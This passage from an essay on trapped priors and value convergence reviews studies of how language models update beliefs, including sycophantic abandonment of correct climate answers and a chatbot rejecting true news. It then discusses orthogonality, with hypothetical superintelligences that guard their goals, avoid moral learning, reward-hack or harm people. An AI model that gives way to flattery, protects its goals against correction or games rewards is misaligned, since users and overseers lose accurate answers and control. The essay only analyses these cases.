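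The result resembles a dogmatic prior, except that these models intended to explore and failed, rather than avoiding an expected disaster. Telling them to consider every candidate had no effect. It did help to remove the list of earlier results from the model's instructions and let it consult the data only through a statistical tool. The model then sought out uncertain options about as much as a Thompson sampler. Akke and colleagues conclude that the list held the models back because they kept basing their choices on the examples in it. Someone who noticed this fault could largely work around it without making the model more intelligent.

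Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, offer a theory of how such agents get stuck. They study tasks in which an agent has to ask questions to find something out, such as guessing a hidden number. Agents built from language models often begin well, then drift into repetitive or useless questions. To describe this, they measure an agent's distance from the truth as

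Ψ = −log(the agent's credence in the true answer)

With natural logarithms, Ψ is 0 when the agent is certain of the truth, about 0.7 at a credence of one half and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. The result depends on the assumption that updating errors grow as the agent gets further from the truth. Beyond some point, each update leaves the agent further from the truth than a perfect Bayesian update would have, by at least m × Ψ − c₀, where m and c₀ are constants for that agent. Even a perfect Bayesian can learn only a limited amount from any single answer. So once the agent is far enough from the truth, its errors outweigh what it learns, and further questions bring it no closer on average. Zou and colleagues call this a belief trap region.

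An agent in such a region fits the definition of a trapped prior well, and the cause is faulty updating, as it was for the woman who counted verdicts about dogs. A perfect updater has no such region. For an imperfect one, the theorem's threshold for Ψ is roughly inversely proportional to m, so halving the error rate doubles the threshold. If an agent was sure to be trapped once its credence in the truth fell to 1 in 100, halving its error rate would lower that point to 1 in 10,000. On this theory, better updating protects an agent a great deal but does not make it immune.

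The assumption needs testing because the rest of the argument depends on it. In one task, the researchers found that errors did grow with distance for two versions of Qwen 2.5, which are far weaker than the best models of 2026. Nobody has shown that the pattern holds in more capable systems.

Zou and colleagues also found that ordinary training can make the problem worse. These agents learn by trial and error, with a reward only at the end. If an agent asks three good questions and then gets stuck for twenty turns, the failure counts against all its questions, so training may teach it to stop asking the good ones. They therefore end a training attempt early when the agent stops narrowing down the possibilities, for example when it repeats itself. Across five tasks, this improved performance by up to 30 points and reduced the text the agents generated by up to 34%.

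### Teaching a model to update

Models can also learn from examples how to update correctly. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) analyses models that another team trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model suggests one of three flights to a user and then sees which one the user wanted. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

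The team trained one copy of the small model Gemma 2 9B on the flights that users really preferred, and another on the guesses of an ideal Bayesian who saw only the evidence available so far. Although some of those guesses were wrong, the model trained on them agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on the right answers. An untrained copy did little better than chance, which was 33%. A likely reason for the difference between the trained models is that the evidence in an early round doesn't fully determine the right answer, while the Bayesian's guess reflects what that evidence supports.

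Tsvilodub and colleagues then used a probe to read both trained models' beliefs about what the user wanted. To test whether the models used these beliefs, they altered the internal activity to match a different belief, such as that the user strongly prefers cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% on this test, while the other scored 52%, close to chance. When the researchers extracted the second model's beliefs and did the Bayesian calculation themselves, agreement with the ideal rose from 69% to 78%. The model had information about the user that it wasn't fully acting on, so a mild form of knowing without acting can occur in a machine that nobody designed to be updateless.

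The experiment used one simple task and small models, none of which began with a strong false belief about the user. It shows that training can improve how a model handles evidence, but not that such training would correct a belief like the one about cakes.

### Beliefs that are only out of date

An exchange with ChatGPT 5.2 in January 2026 looks like a clear example of a trapped prior. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking the chatbot why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize. It replied that she hadn't, and that he must be thinking of the Sakharov Prize, which the European Parliament awards. Earp then pasted in a sentence from the *New York Times* that mentioned her Nobel. The chatbot called the sentence factually wrong, suggested that the newspaper had mixed up the two prizes and recommended a correction.

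Machado had won the prize only a few months earlier, probably after the model's training data ended. In that case its belief was out of date but not necessarily trapped. If the model searched the web, found the Nobel committee's announcement and accepted it, it had only lacked recent news. The belief would be trapped if the model dismissed the announcement as another mistake, and every later report as well.

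The reply to the newspaper quotation was still poor reasoning. Suppose the model gave Machado's Nobel a probability of 1% and, because users sometimes invent quotations, judged the passage only 50 times as likely if she had won as if she hadn't. The odds should have risen from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%, which is too high for a flat denial. The model also seems to have treated its lack of information as evidence. If an event happened after the training data ended, the data won't mention it. They also won't mention it if it never happened, so the missing mention has a likelihood ratio of 1.

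Models can make this allowance. When Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama about events after its training data ended, it declined to answer about half the time because the events were too recent for it to know about. After they implanted a false story about such an event, it declined only about a fifth of the time.

### Giving up correct answers

A model can also change its answer too easily. On 16 November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a report on chatbots and climate science at the COP31 climate conference. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the researchers tested up to 33 models, and that the best ones answered most questions correctly but often abandoned established facts when a user disagreed. To test this, the researchers repeatedly challenged correct answers from 15 models. According to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати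 неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about 80% of the changes from correct to incorrect answers came at the first objection. Every model eventually agreed with some false claim. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean every model changed every answer.

A user's objection is usually weak evidence that a model's answer is wrong. *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models got about 90% of neutral questions right, so the odds that a typical answer is right are 9 to 1. An objection would lower those odds to even only if users were nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. That seems unlikely on climate change, where many people reject well-established findings.

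We can't tell from the figures whether the models changed their beliefs or only what they said. Training often rewards answers that users like, so a model might agree with a user while still internally representing its original answer as true. A probe could help distinguish these cases. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to argue a model out of a false belief, because the model may still hold the belief after it says it agrees.

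A model that gives in readily can still have trapped priors. The models with implanted beliefs defended falsehoods through four turns of well-informed argument, while the models in the climate study often dropped true answers after one objection. These were different models in different tests, so a single model may not show both behaviors. If one does, how firmly it holds a claim may depend more on how it was trained on that claim than on whether the claim is true.

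## Whether intelligence would lead a reasoner to moral truths

The falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted in language models concerned ovens, golfers and gravity, and somebody could check every one of them. The value convergence claim depends on truths that may be much harder to check. The argument for it from moral truth has four premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone's attitudes are.
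2. Any sufficiently intelligent reasoner would come to believe them.
3. Believing them brings some motivation to act on them.
4. That motivation would prevail over the reasoner's other goals.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give only a 41% chance to all four together. Values could still converge without intelligence being the cause, for instance if people built every superintelligence with the same goals.

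In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) combines nearly the same assumptions into what he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true. He remarks that if it were, the universe would be beautifully benign, because its laws would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter would work against whatever is objectively bad.

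Trapped priors are relevant to the second premise because a reasoner could have one about a moral truth and so never come to believe that truth. The third premise is a form of moral internalism, and both it and the fourth raise separate questions about motivation.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's 2012 statement of the orthogonality thesis describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, not as a means to something else. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent mind could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid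 would not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people wrongly use it to support much stronger claims about how likely AI is to be hostile. That criticism is fair, but possibility is enough here, because the value convergence claim covers every sufficiently intelligent reasoner and a single possible exception would refute it. A weaker claim, that most such reasoners would converge, could still be true.

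Bostrom supposes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts which any fully rational agent would comprehend, and that comprehending them necessarily motivates the agent. Even then, he says, an agent could have perfect instrumental rationality but lack some other faculty needed to comprehend those facts fully. So he does not have to deny that there are moral truths; he grants the first and third premises and points out that the second could still be false.

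He doesn't say what this faculty might be. A colour-blind person also lacks a faculty, but can find out which apples are red by using an instrument or asking a friend. If moral facts had no measurable effects, an agent without a moral faculty would have no instrument to use, but it could still ask people.

One critic of Bostrom thinks a superhuman reasoner would have to learn from people in any case. The critic argues that most plans that affect people depend on predicting what they will do, which depends partly on their moral beliefs, so a good planner would need to understand morality. It would certainly need to understand what people believe about morality. But it could know exactly which acts people think are wrong without believing that any act is wrong, just as an atheist historian can predict what a medieval monk would have called a sin without believing in sin.

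### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Bostrom uses Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays as an example of someone who may lack a part of rationality without lacking intelligence. Parfit gave the man no false beliefs. He knows that the operation on Tuesday will hurt more than the one on Wednesday, that he is the one who will suffer, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit used the example to argue against the view that preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with each other and with the facts. That view seems to count the man as rational, and Parfit thought he plainly wasn't.

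The same critic objects that the man's planning would not be flawless for every goal. Suppose he accepts ten units of pain every Tuesday to avoid one unit every Wednesday. This would be a terrible plan for minimizing his lifetime suffering, since it adds a net 468 units of pain a year. But that isn't his goal, and any agent will look incompetent if we judge it by a goal it isn't pursuing.

A better version of the objection is that he will predictably change his mind. Say he has a mild operation booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay $10 to exchange it for an agonizing one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay $100 to change back. He would then have the operation he started with and $110 less. A good planner would foresee this on Monday, and would either keep his money or pay someone to make sure he couldn't back out. So he can plan well, but some of his effort will go into guarding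 against his own changes of mind.

In 2009, the philosopher Sharon Street defended a more stable version of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man doesn't care about Tuesday pain even while he is feeling it, so his preferences don't change when Tuesday comes. Street argues that he is not so obviously irrational if we imagine him in detail. He feels the pain but stays calm, as a monk might on hot coals. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that this man hardly suffers on Tuesdays, so he just has the ordinary preference for getting pain over with when it won't bother him.

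Chappell proposes a test in which a machine could give the man either moderate suffering on Wednesday or agony on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that Tuesday is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the agony, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

Chappell's reply seems right, but it doesn't support the value convergence claim. The man who chose the agony could carry out his choice with perfect skill, and no measurement or calculation would show him that he had made a mistake. In *Knowing What Matters* (2012), Chappell similarly grants that there could be aliens who sincerely think pain is good, and who find people bizarre for denying what seems obvious to them. He is a moral realist and thinks the aliens are wrong, but he doesn't think they are inconsistent.

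### Whether a general reasoner would question its goals

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a mind intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be able to think about ethics. Their paper *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) reconstructs the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. An AI would escape human control by having general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

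Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. A machine that can think about being turned off is already reasoning about more than the game, so they see no reason it would stop before asking whether the task was worth doing.

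Häggström answers that the machine could ask whether some things are more important than winning at Go, but might not reach the conclusion Müller and Cannon expect. A superintelligent machine can consider any thought that people can, including the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence makes it less likely to accept that thought, because it is false. If the machine takes "more important" to mean "leads to more wins at Go", then it is also false that some things are more important than winning. A machine built to make paperclips might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would almost always keep the one it had. Häggström's exception is a case where a stronger machine threatens to destroy it unless it changes its goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

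Müller and Cannon can point out that people question their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. But people have many conflicting desires and are often unsure what they want. Häggström suspects that their flexibility comes from this confusion and is not a sign of greater intelligence. One of Müller and Cannon's comparisons also fits his view. They contrast a foot soldier, who only follows orders, with a general, who has to keep rethinking which goals matter and may decide to lose a battle. But the general gives up the battle to win the war, and hasn't questioned whether the war is worth winning.

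Häggström admits that his reply is somewhat circular. He assumes that the machine can judge goals only by the goal it already has, which a believer in the Tall Order would deny. So the two sides are back to disagreeing about their original premises. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think that a general reasoner could ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, but they don't show that it would find the right answer. Asking a question may not help to answer it, as when someone asks whether the universe is five minutes old.

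### Comparing ethics with mathematics

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, by Bentham's Bulldog, offers a reason to think a superhuman reasoner would discover moral truths. Bentham's Bulldog is about 85% confident in moral realism and gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds. On this view, being able to imagine a brilliant mind devoted to paperclips doesn't settle the question, because we can also imagine a brilliant mind that reasons perfectly except that it rejects evolution. We still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, because it can reason in general. It would also know calculus, and that there can't be a married bachelor. Mathematical and logical facts like these have no effects to detect, so minds must learn them some other way. If a mind can discover them by reasoning, it might discover moral facts the same way.

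Mathematics is a natural comparison for morality. The most basic moral truths, if there are any, are often thought to hold no matter how the world turns out, as mathematical truths do, so a reasoner would have to find them by thinking. Evolution is a less helpful comparison because it left fossils and shared genes, and a mind that denied it would keep making false predictions about them.

A reasoner can notice a mathematical mistake by checking the work or by seeing a plan fail. Someone who thinks that 1,001 is not divisible by 7 will reach a contradiction after one line of division, and checking a longer proof can expose subtler mistakes. If an engineer adds up the loads on a bridge wrongly, the bridge may fall down, whatever the engineer's goals were. A superhuman planner will therefore know a great deal of mathematics.

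Chappell's aliens would get neither kind of warning. They can think about the goodness of pain for as long as they like without contradicting themselves, and their bridges will still stand. A realist could reply that they would reach a contradiction if they thought harder. Nobody can rule that out, but nobody has found one, and Chappell believes there isn't one.

Even in mathematics, proofs start from axioms. A reader of *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* compares people's basic moral assumptions with the axioms of Euclid's geometry, which people long took to be the only ones possible. One of Euclid's axioms implies that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. But on a globe, two lines that leave the North Pole at right angles to each other also meet the equator at right angles, so the triangle they form with the equator has angles that add up to 270 degrees. Both geometries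 are consistent. Bentham's Bulldog replied that someone would have to be very stupid to think that 1 + 1 = 3, but not to accept the orthogonality thesis. This doesn't refute the reader's point, because a superhuman reasoner wouldn't be stupid and may have started from different moral assumptions.

A navigator has a practical way to choose between flat and curved geometry, because a ship that crossed an ocean using flat geometry would miss the harbour. Voyages provide no such test of whether pain is bad, since a captain's being wrong about it would not make a voyage go wrong.

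Some philosophers of mathematics think there is no need to choose. Matti Eklund describes a pluralist view on which, roughly, every coherent conception of mathematical objects has some objects that fit it. If so, a mathematician with consistent axioms must be describing something real, which explains how reasoning leads to the truth. On a similar view of ethics, there would be facts about what people ought to do and equally real facts about what they "ought*" to do, where "ought*" is the word the aliens use when they recommend causing pain. Any sufficiently intelligent reasoner could then learn both sets of facts.

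Pluralism makes moral knowledge easy to get, but a reasoner would still have to decide which set of moral truths to live by. Clarke-Doane (2026) observes in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that conclusions about what we should do, unlike conclusions in science, ideally lead to action. A mathematician can study two geometries without choosing between them, but a person who could save five lives by killing someone must either do it or not. Two reasoners could therefore know all the same facts and act in opposite ways.

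The analogy with mathematics supports part of what Bentham's Bulldog hopes for. Many moral outlooks are inconsistent, and a capable reasoner would be good at noticing that. If it condemned cruelty to dogs and ignored cruelty to pigs, it would look for a relevant difference and might change its mind on finding none. Häggström passes on a suggestion from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that there might be a moderate number of stable outlooks, with a reasoner's starting point determining which one it reached. This falls between the orthogonality thesis, on which a reasoner that kept revising its goals could end up almost anywhere, and the Tall Order, on which it could end up in only one place.

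### Whether moral intuitions are evidence

Many philosophers would say this leaves out the most important evidence, which is that pain seems bad. Chappell thinks a reasonable person takes the badness of pain as a provisional starting point. If intuitions like this count as evidence, a reasoner might have plenty of evidence for moral truths without any special instrument.

Chappell, like Parfit, believes that moral facts have no effects. If so, whatever made people averse to pain, such as evolution or upbringing, would have done so whether or not pain was bad. A thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature because it would probably have been different if the temperature had been. If the intuition that pain is bad is equally likely whether or not it is true, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it isn't evidence that pain is bad.

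Street argues that realists should doubt their own morality. Countless outlooks are consistent, including those of a coherent Caligula and of someone who lives to count blades of grass. If causes unrelated to the moral truth determined which outlook people have, it would be a striking coincidence if they had the right one. She compares a realist who claims to have the right one to someone who insists, for no good reason, that they have won the New York Lottery.

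Chappell replies that the odds in a lottery are equal because a chance process picks the winner, but no chance process picked the moral truth, so he sees no reason to start with equal odds. He considers it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and thinks Street has given him no reason to change his mind. He acknowledges that this relies on his own moral judgement, but says everyone has to start from what seems true to them. We also can't prove without circularity that the sun's past risings are evidence that it will rise tomorrow, yet the possibility of anti-inductive minds makes hardly anyone lose confidence in induction.

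This may well justify people in trusting their moral views, but it is a much weaker reason to expect other minds to share them. An anti-inductive mind would never become superhuman at getting what it wants, which creates pressure toward agreement about induction. Morality lacks this pressure, because a mind could think pain is good without failing at anything except avoiding pain, which it wouldn't be trying to do.

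On Chappell's account, the intuition also works more like a prior than evidence. He starts out confident that pain is bad. Suppose another reasoner starts out giving this a probability of one in a billion. Evidence could soon overcome a prior that low on an ordinary factual claim. But if the badness of pain makes no difference to what anyone observes, the reasoner can examine every nerve in a suffering animal and its credence will still be one in a billion. Interviewing a million people who all say pain is bad won't change its credence either, if it thinks they would say so whether or not it was true.

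A reasoner that gives intuitions no weight counts as having a trapped prior only if intuitions are evidence, since otherwise it has no evidence to respond to. Chappell says that nothing guarantees an agent will end up with the right starting points, and that there is no neutral procedure for testing them. He thinks people who have the right ones were lucky in the minds they got, but he denies that this makes their conclusions lucky guesses.

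Realists can avoid the problem by identifying moral facts with facts that do have effects. For example, if calling an act wrong just means that it reduces the total of pleasure minus suffering, then a capable reasoner can learn which acts are wrong much as it learns anything else. This makes the second premise easy to accept but the third harder. Häggström imagines telling the Go machine that killing everyone would reduce this total, or would violate the Ten Commandments. The machine could agree and still not care. Believing that an act violates the Ten Commandments motivates only those who already want to keep them. It seems difficult to find a kind of moral fact that every intelligent reasoner would both discover and care about.

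### If there are no moral truths

If moral realism is false, the first premise fails and there are no independent moral truths for a reasoner to miss. Reflection might still lead it to the same values as other reasoners. Constructivist philosophers think that moral truths, so far as there are any, depend on what agents would accept if they reasoned properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes two main versions of this view, which have opposite implications for whether reasoners' values would converge.

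Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that when people choose a goal after reflection, they treat it as worth pursuing because they have chosen it. This commits them to valuing their own capacity to choose rationally, and so to valuing it in everybody else. On her view, a Mafioso who is loyal to his family and ruthless to outsiders has failed to reason consistently. If this is right, intelligence alone could lead every agent to respect others, and no trapped prior about a moral fact could prevent this. Critics reply that something can be necessary for valuing without being valuable itself. For example, people need oxygen to value anything, but this doesn't commit them to valuing oxygen for its own sake.

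Street's version follows Hume. What an agent has reason to do depends on the values it happens to start with, so her perfectly coherent Caligula has reason to torture people for fun and isn't missing any truth. A reasoner could still be wrong about what its own values commit it to, and intelligence should help with that kind of mistake because it is a matter of consistency. But if Caligula made such a mistake, correcting it would bring his actions closer to his values, which favor torture.

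Kahane (2017) raises a bleaker possibility in *If Nothing Matters*. Realists could be right that when people say something matters, they mean that it matters objectively, while their opponents are right that nothing does. A superhuman reasoner might then discover that nothing matters, and people might be unable to accept it.

### When people are the ones who are wrong

These arguments don't give people a privileged position. A reasoner certain that pain is good and the humans who disagreed with it would each expect their own credences to be more accurate. Häggström recalls a case Bostrom discusses in which moral truths exist and require producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on them would turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into whatever felt the most pleasure per kilogram. Most people would take this as proof that the machine had gone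 wrong, but in Bostrom's case they would be resisting a moral truth.

Parfit worried that if many people would deeply disagree with us even after thinking under ideal conditions, it would be hard to explain how we could be so special as to recognize truths that they can't. He therefore argued that people would mostly come to agree under such conditions. Chappell thinks that whether disagreement should worry us depends on where it comes from. If two people share their basic standards but reach different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake, and each has some reason to suspect themselves. But if both have reasoned perfectly from different starting points, their disagreement doesn't show that either made a mistake, and it should trouble them no more than an imaginary opponent would.

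An AI that got its moral starting points from human writing could disagree with people in the first way. If it reasoned from those starting points more carefully than anyone had before, and concluded that people were badly wrong about how they treat farm animals, people would have good reason to look for a mistake in their own thinking. If it had started from the belief that suffering is good, its conclusion would give them no more reason to doubt themselves than Chappell's aliens do.

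## Whether knowing moral truths would change a reasoner's goals

Suppose a superhuman reasoner that builds paperclips discovers the moral truths, including that killing people to make more paperclips is wrong. For the value convergence claim to follow, this knowledge would have to motivate it not to kill, and that motivation would have to be stronger than its desire for paperclips.

### The person who knows and doesn't care

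A professor of ethics might explain better than anyone why it is wrong to rob his elderly aunt, then rob her and feel no guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) calls such a person an amoralist. Moral internalists, as Bromwich (2013) defines their view, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. They therefore deny that the professor really judges the robbery to be wrong. Externalists think he knows it is wrong, and that caring about morality, as most people do, is separate from knowing what it requires. They also point to people with depression, who may be sure they ought to help a friend but feel no motivation to do it.

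Philosophers also disagree about whether a belief can motivate anyone by itself. Believing that an antibiotic will cure your infection won't make you take it if you don't care about being cured. Followers of David Hume think moral beliefs work the same way. On their view, a machine that wanted only paperclips could learn every moral truth and still have no desire that would lead it to act on them. Others, such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, think a moral belief can be enough to motivate someone. According to the encyclopedia entry, Hume's view is probably still the dominant one.

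In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. The convergence argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower.

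Psychopaths may be real amoralists, but the evidence is mixed. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French students ten dilemmas. In one, deadly fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the student can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether this would be acceptable and whether they would do it. Students who scored ten points higher on a questionnaire about emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, had about 1.5 times the odds of being willing to do it, but they were not clearly more or less likely to call it acceptable.

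This fits the idea that someone can judge as others do and choose differently. But the choices were hypothetical, the difference between the two effects may be due to chance, and many people would say that diverting the fumes is right. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* also found that psychopathy alters moral judgements about frightening people. Some psychopaths may therefore not fully recognise what is wrong, which would make them poor examples of people who recognise it and don't care.

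### Beliefs that motivate

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), John Danaher describes an objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that he calls the motivating belief objection. It holds that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones, and that accurate moral beliefs motivate agents to act on them. Since morality forbids some goals, the more intelligent an agent is, the less likely it is to keep a forbidden goal.

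Bostrom had replied that an agent might have some other desire strong enough to overwhelm its moral beliefs. Danaher doubts this because he thinks a moral belief, by its nature, gives you a decisive reason to do something or to refrain. If so, a paperclip maker that understood why killing is wrong could not treat the wrongness as something that enough paperclips could outweigh.

The critic who argued that planning around people requires understanding their morals also claims, in *the domain of orthogonality*, that if those morals reflect truths that motivate anyone who grasps them, a machine would become moral while planning to harm people. The critic admits that implicit knowledge of these truths might not be enough to motivate the machine, and that a machine powerful enough to ignore human resistance wouldn't need to predict people.

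I think the weak point is the step from a decisive reason to a decisive motive.

A smoker who knows that cigarettes are killing him may agree that he has a decisive reason to stop and still light another. J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato the view that anyone who truly sees the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motives. Even internalists therefore have little support for the further premise that moral motivation would prevail.

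*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that people fail to do what they have most reason to do because of weakness of will, which a fully rational AI would not have. But an AI without weakness of will would also pursue whatever it wanted most more steadily, even if what it wanted most was to make paperclips.

In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher is inclined to accept some version of his objection, but he thinks realism and internalism are so uncertain that people should proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true.

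### What internalism leaves open

Dung argues that even if internalism were true, it would not make a superintelligence moral. Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. But Dung grants for the sake of argument the strong version of internalism, that moral judgements always motivate whoever makes them.

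Internalists say that the professor who robs his aunt uses the word "wrong" without fully meaning it, perhaps only to report what other people call wrong. Internalism doesn't rule out a superintelligence that writes the best ethics papers ever published, says that killing is wrong, and turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

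An externalist would say that this machine believes the truth without acting on it, and an internalist would say that it never believed the truth. Its plans are the same either way. Even on the internalist's description, it could have handled every piece of evidence correctly, because it lacks only a motive.

Someone could hold that understanding what is right would motivate any mind. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, calls this view "universalist moral internalism" and says most modern philosophers mean something else by internalism. Its defenders can insist that a paperclip maker doesn't truly understand goodness. But the machine might predict with extreme accuracy everything people say and think about goodness, and lacking that understanding might not make it worse at anything.

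Dung also responds to an argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If they do, a machine with general intelligence would probably acquire moral abilities too. Dung can accept this, because having moral abilities doesn't require having moral goals. A chess player can work out her opponent's best move without wanting her opponent to play it. Likewise, a superintelligence could be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do without wanting to do it.

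### Why an agent would protect its goals

A superintelligence that didn't want to be moral would usually have no reason to start wanting to. Dung's own summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. Changing that goal would be bad for the team, since he might then join the other side. In Yudkowsky's example, Gandhi doesn't want people to die, so he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people. Häggström's paperclip machine would keep its goal for a similar reason.

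Gandhi, however, gets to choose. If moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might change simply by learning something, with no chance to refuse. An agent that foresaw this could decide not to learn it. Suppose it expects to make a million paperclips. Studying ethics would help it deal with people and raise its output by 2%, but there is a 5% chance that the study would convert it, after which it would make none. If it studies, it expects to make

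0.95 × 1,020,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 969,000

paperclips, so it leaves ethics alone. Good's theorem about free evidence gives it no reason to look, because the theorem assumes that the agent will use what it learns to pursue the goals it has now. The more confident this agent was that moral truths motivate whoever learns them, the more reason it would have to stay ignorant of them. Universalist internalism could therefore lead a capable agent to leave moral truths untested.

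### Goals that have to be learned

These arguments assume that the agent already knows exactly what it wants. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an agent with a complex goal would not know this. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that can never hold paper because all the paper has become paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine must work out some of its final goal for itself.

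Petersen argues that an agent can correct its final goals by using coherence, the fitting together of its beliefs and aims, as the standard. An agent can learn that a subsidiary goal is mistaken by seeing that it doesn't serve some further goal. A final goal doesn't serve a further goal, so any standard for correcting it would seem to be the real final goal. Petersen replies that coherence is too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to do something like this kind of correction when they work out what they really want from life.

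Petersen then applies coherence over time, since an agent that plans ahead has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can be copied and rewritten, a future self does not differ sharply from a descendant that carries on the same project. The machine will notice that it stands in the same relation to the people who built it, so their intentions will help settle its own goal. It can work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper. Its builders also inherited aims from other people and shared aims with them, so it finds no clear place to stop including other people's goals. It ends up trying to reconcile everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

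A critic could object to several steps in this argument. An agent shapes its future selves because they can advance its present goal, but once it exists, its makers' intentions don't help it do that. People use contraception even though they know that evolution shaped their desires in ways that led to reproduction. The lack of a sharp line between an agent and others also doesn't show that it must care about others as much as itself. There is no sharp line between friends and acquaintances, yet most people care more about their friends. Petersen concedes that coherence alone may not be enough, because of cases like the coherent Caligula.

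He also makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify one kind of paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal. Dung points out that many current systems learn by trial and error to maximize a reward someone else specified. Some have become very good at collecting points in a video game by moving in circles forever. It remains open whether such simple rewards could also train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

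Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he called the comfort his earlier paper offered "pretty cold". Even if his argument worked, the machine would arrive at what people want, and it would reach moral truth only if what people want, once reconciled, is right.

### Why behaviour may not reveal the failure

If a machine mistreats animals, its choices may not show whether it doubts that this is wrong or doesn't care. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader observed that the strength of a motive can be measured only against other motives. Doubt about a duty can weaken the motive to fulfill it, relative to other motives, just as indifference can.

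Suppose two machines both want paperclips, and a weight of 1 on the duty not to hurt animals means treating harm to one animal as being as bad as losing 1,000 paperclips. The first machine gives the duty a weight of 1 but a credence of only 0.001. The second is certain of the duty but gives it a weight of only 0.001. If only credence times weight matters to their choices, each counts the harm as

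0.001 × 1 × 1,000 = 1 paperclip

and will hurt an animal for anything more than that. No list of such choices, however long, would tell them apart.

New arguments could. Suppose both hear independent arguments for the duty, each 100 times as likely if the duty is real as if it isn't.

| Arguments heard | Doubting machine's credence | Paperclips it would give up to spare an animal | Paperclips the indifferent machine would give up |
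|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 91 | 1 |
| 2 | 90.9% | 909 | 1 |

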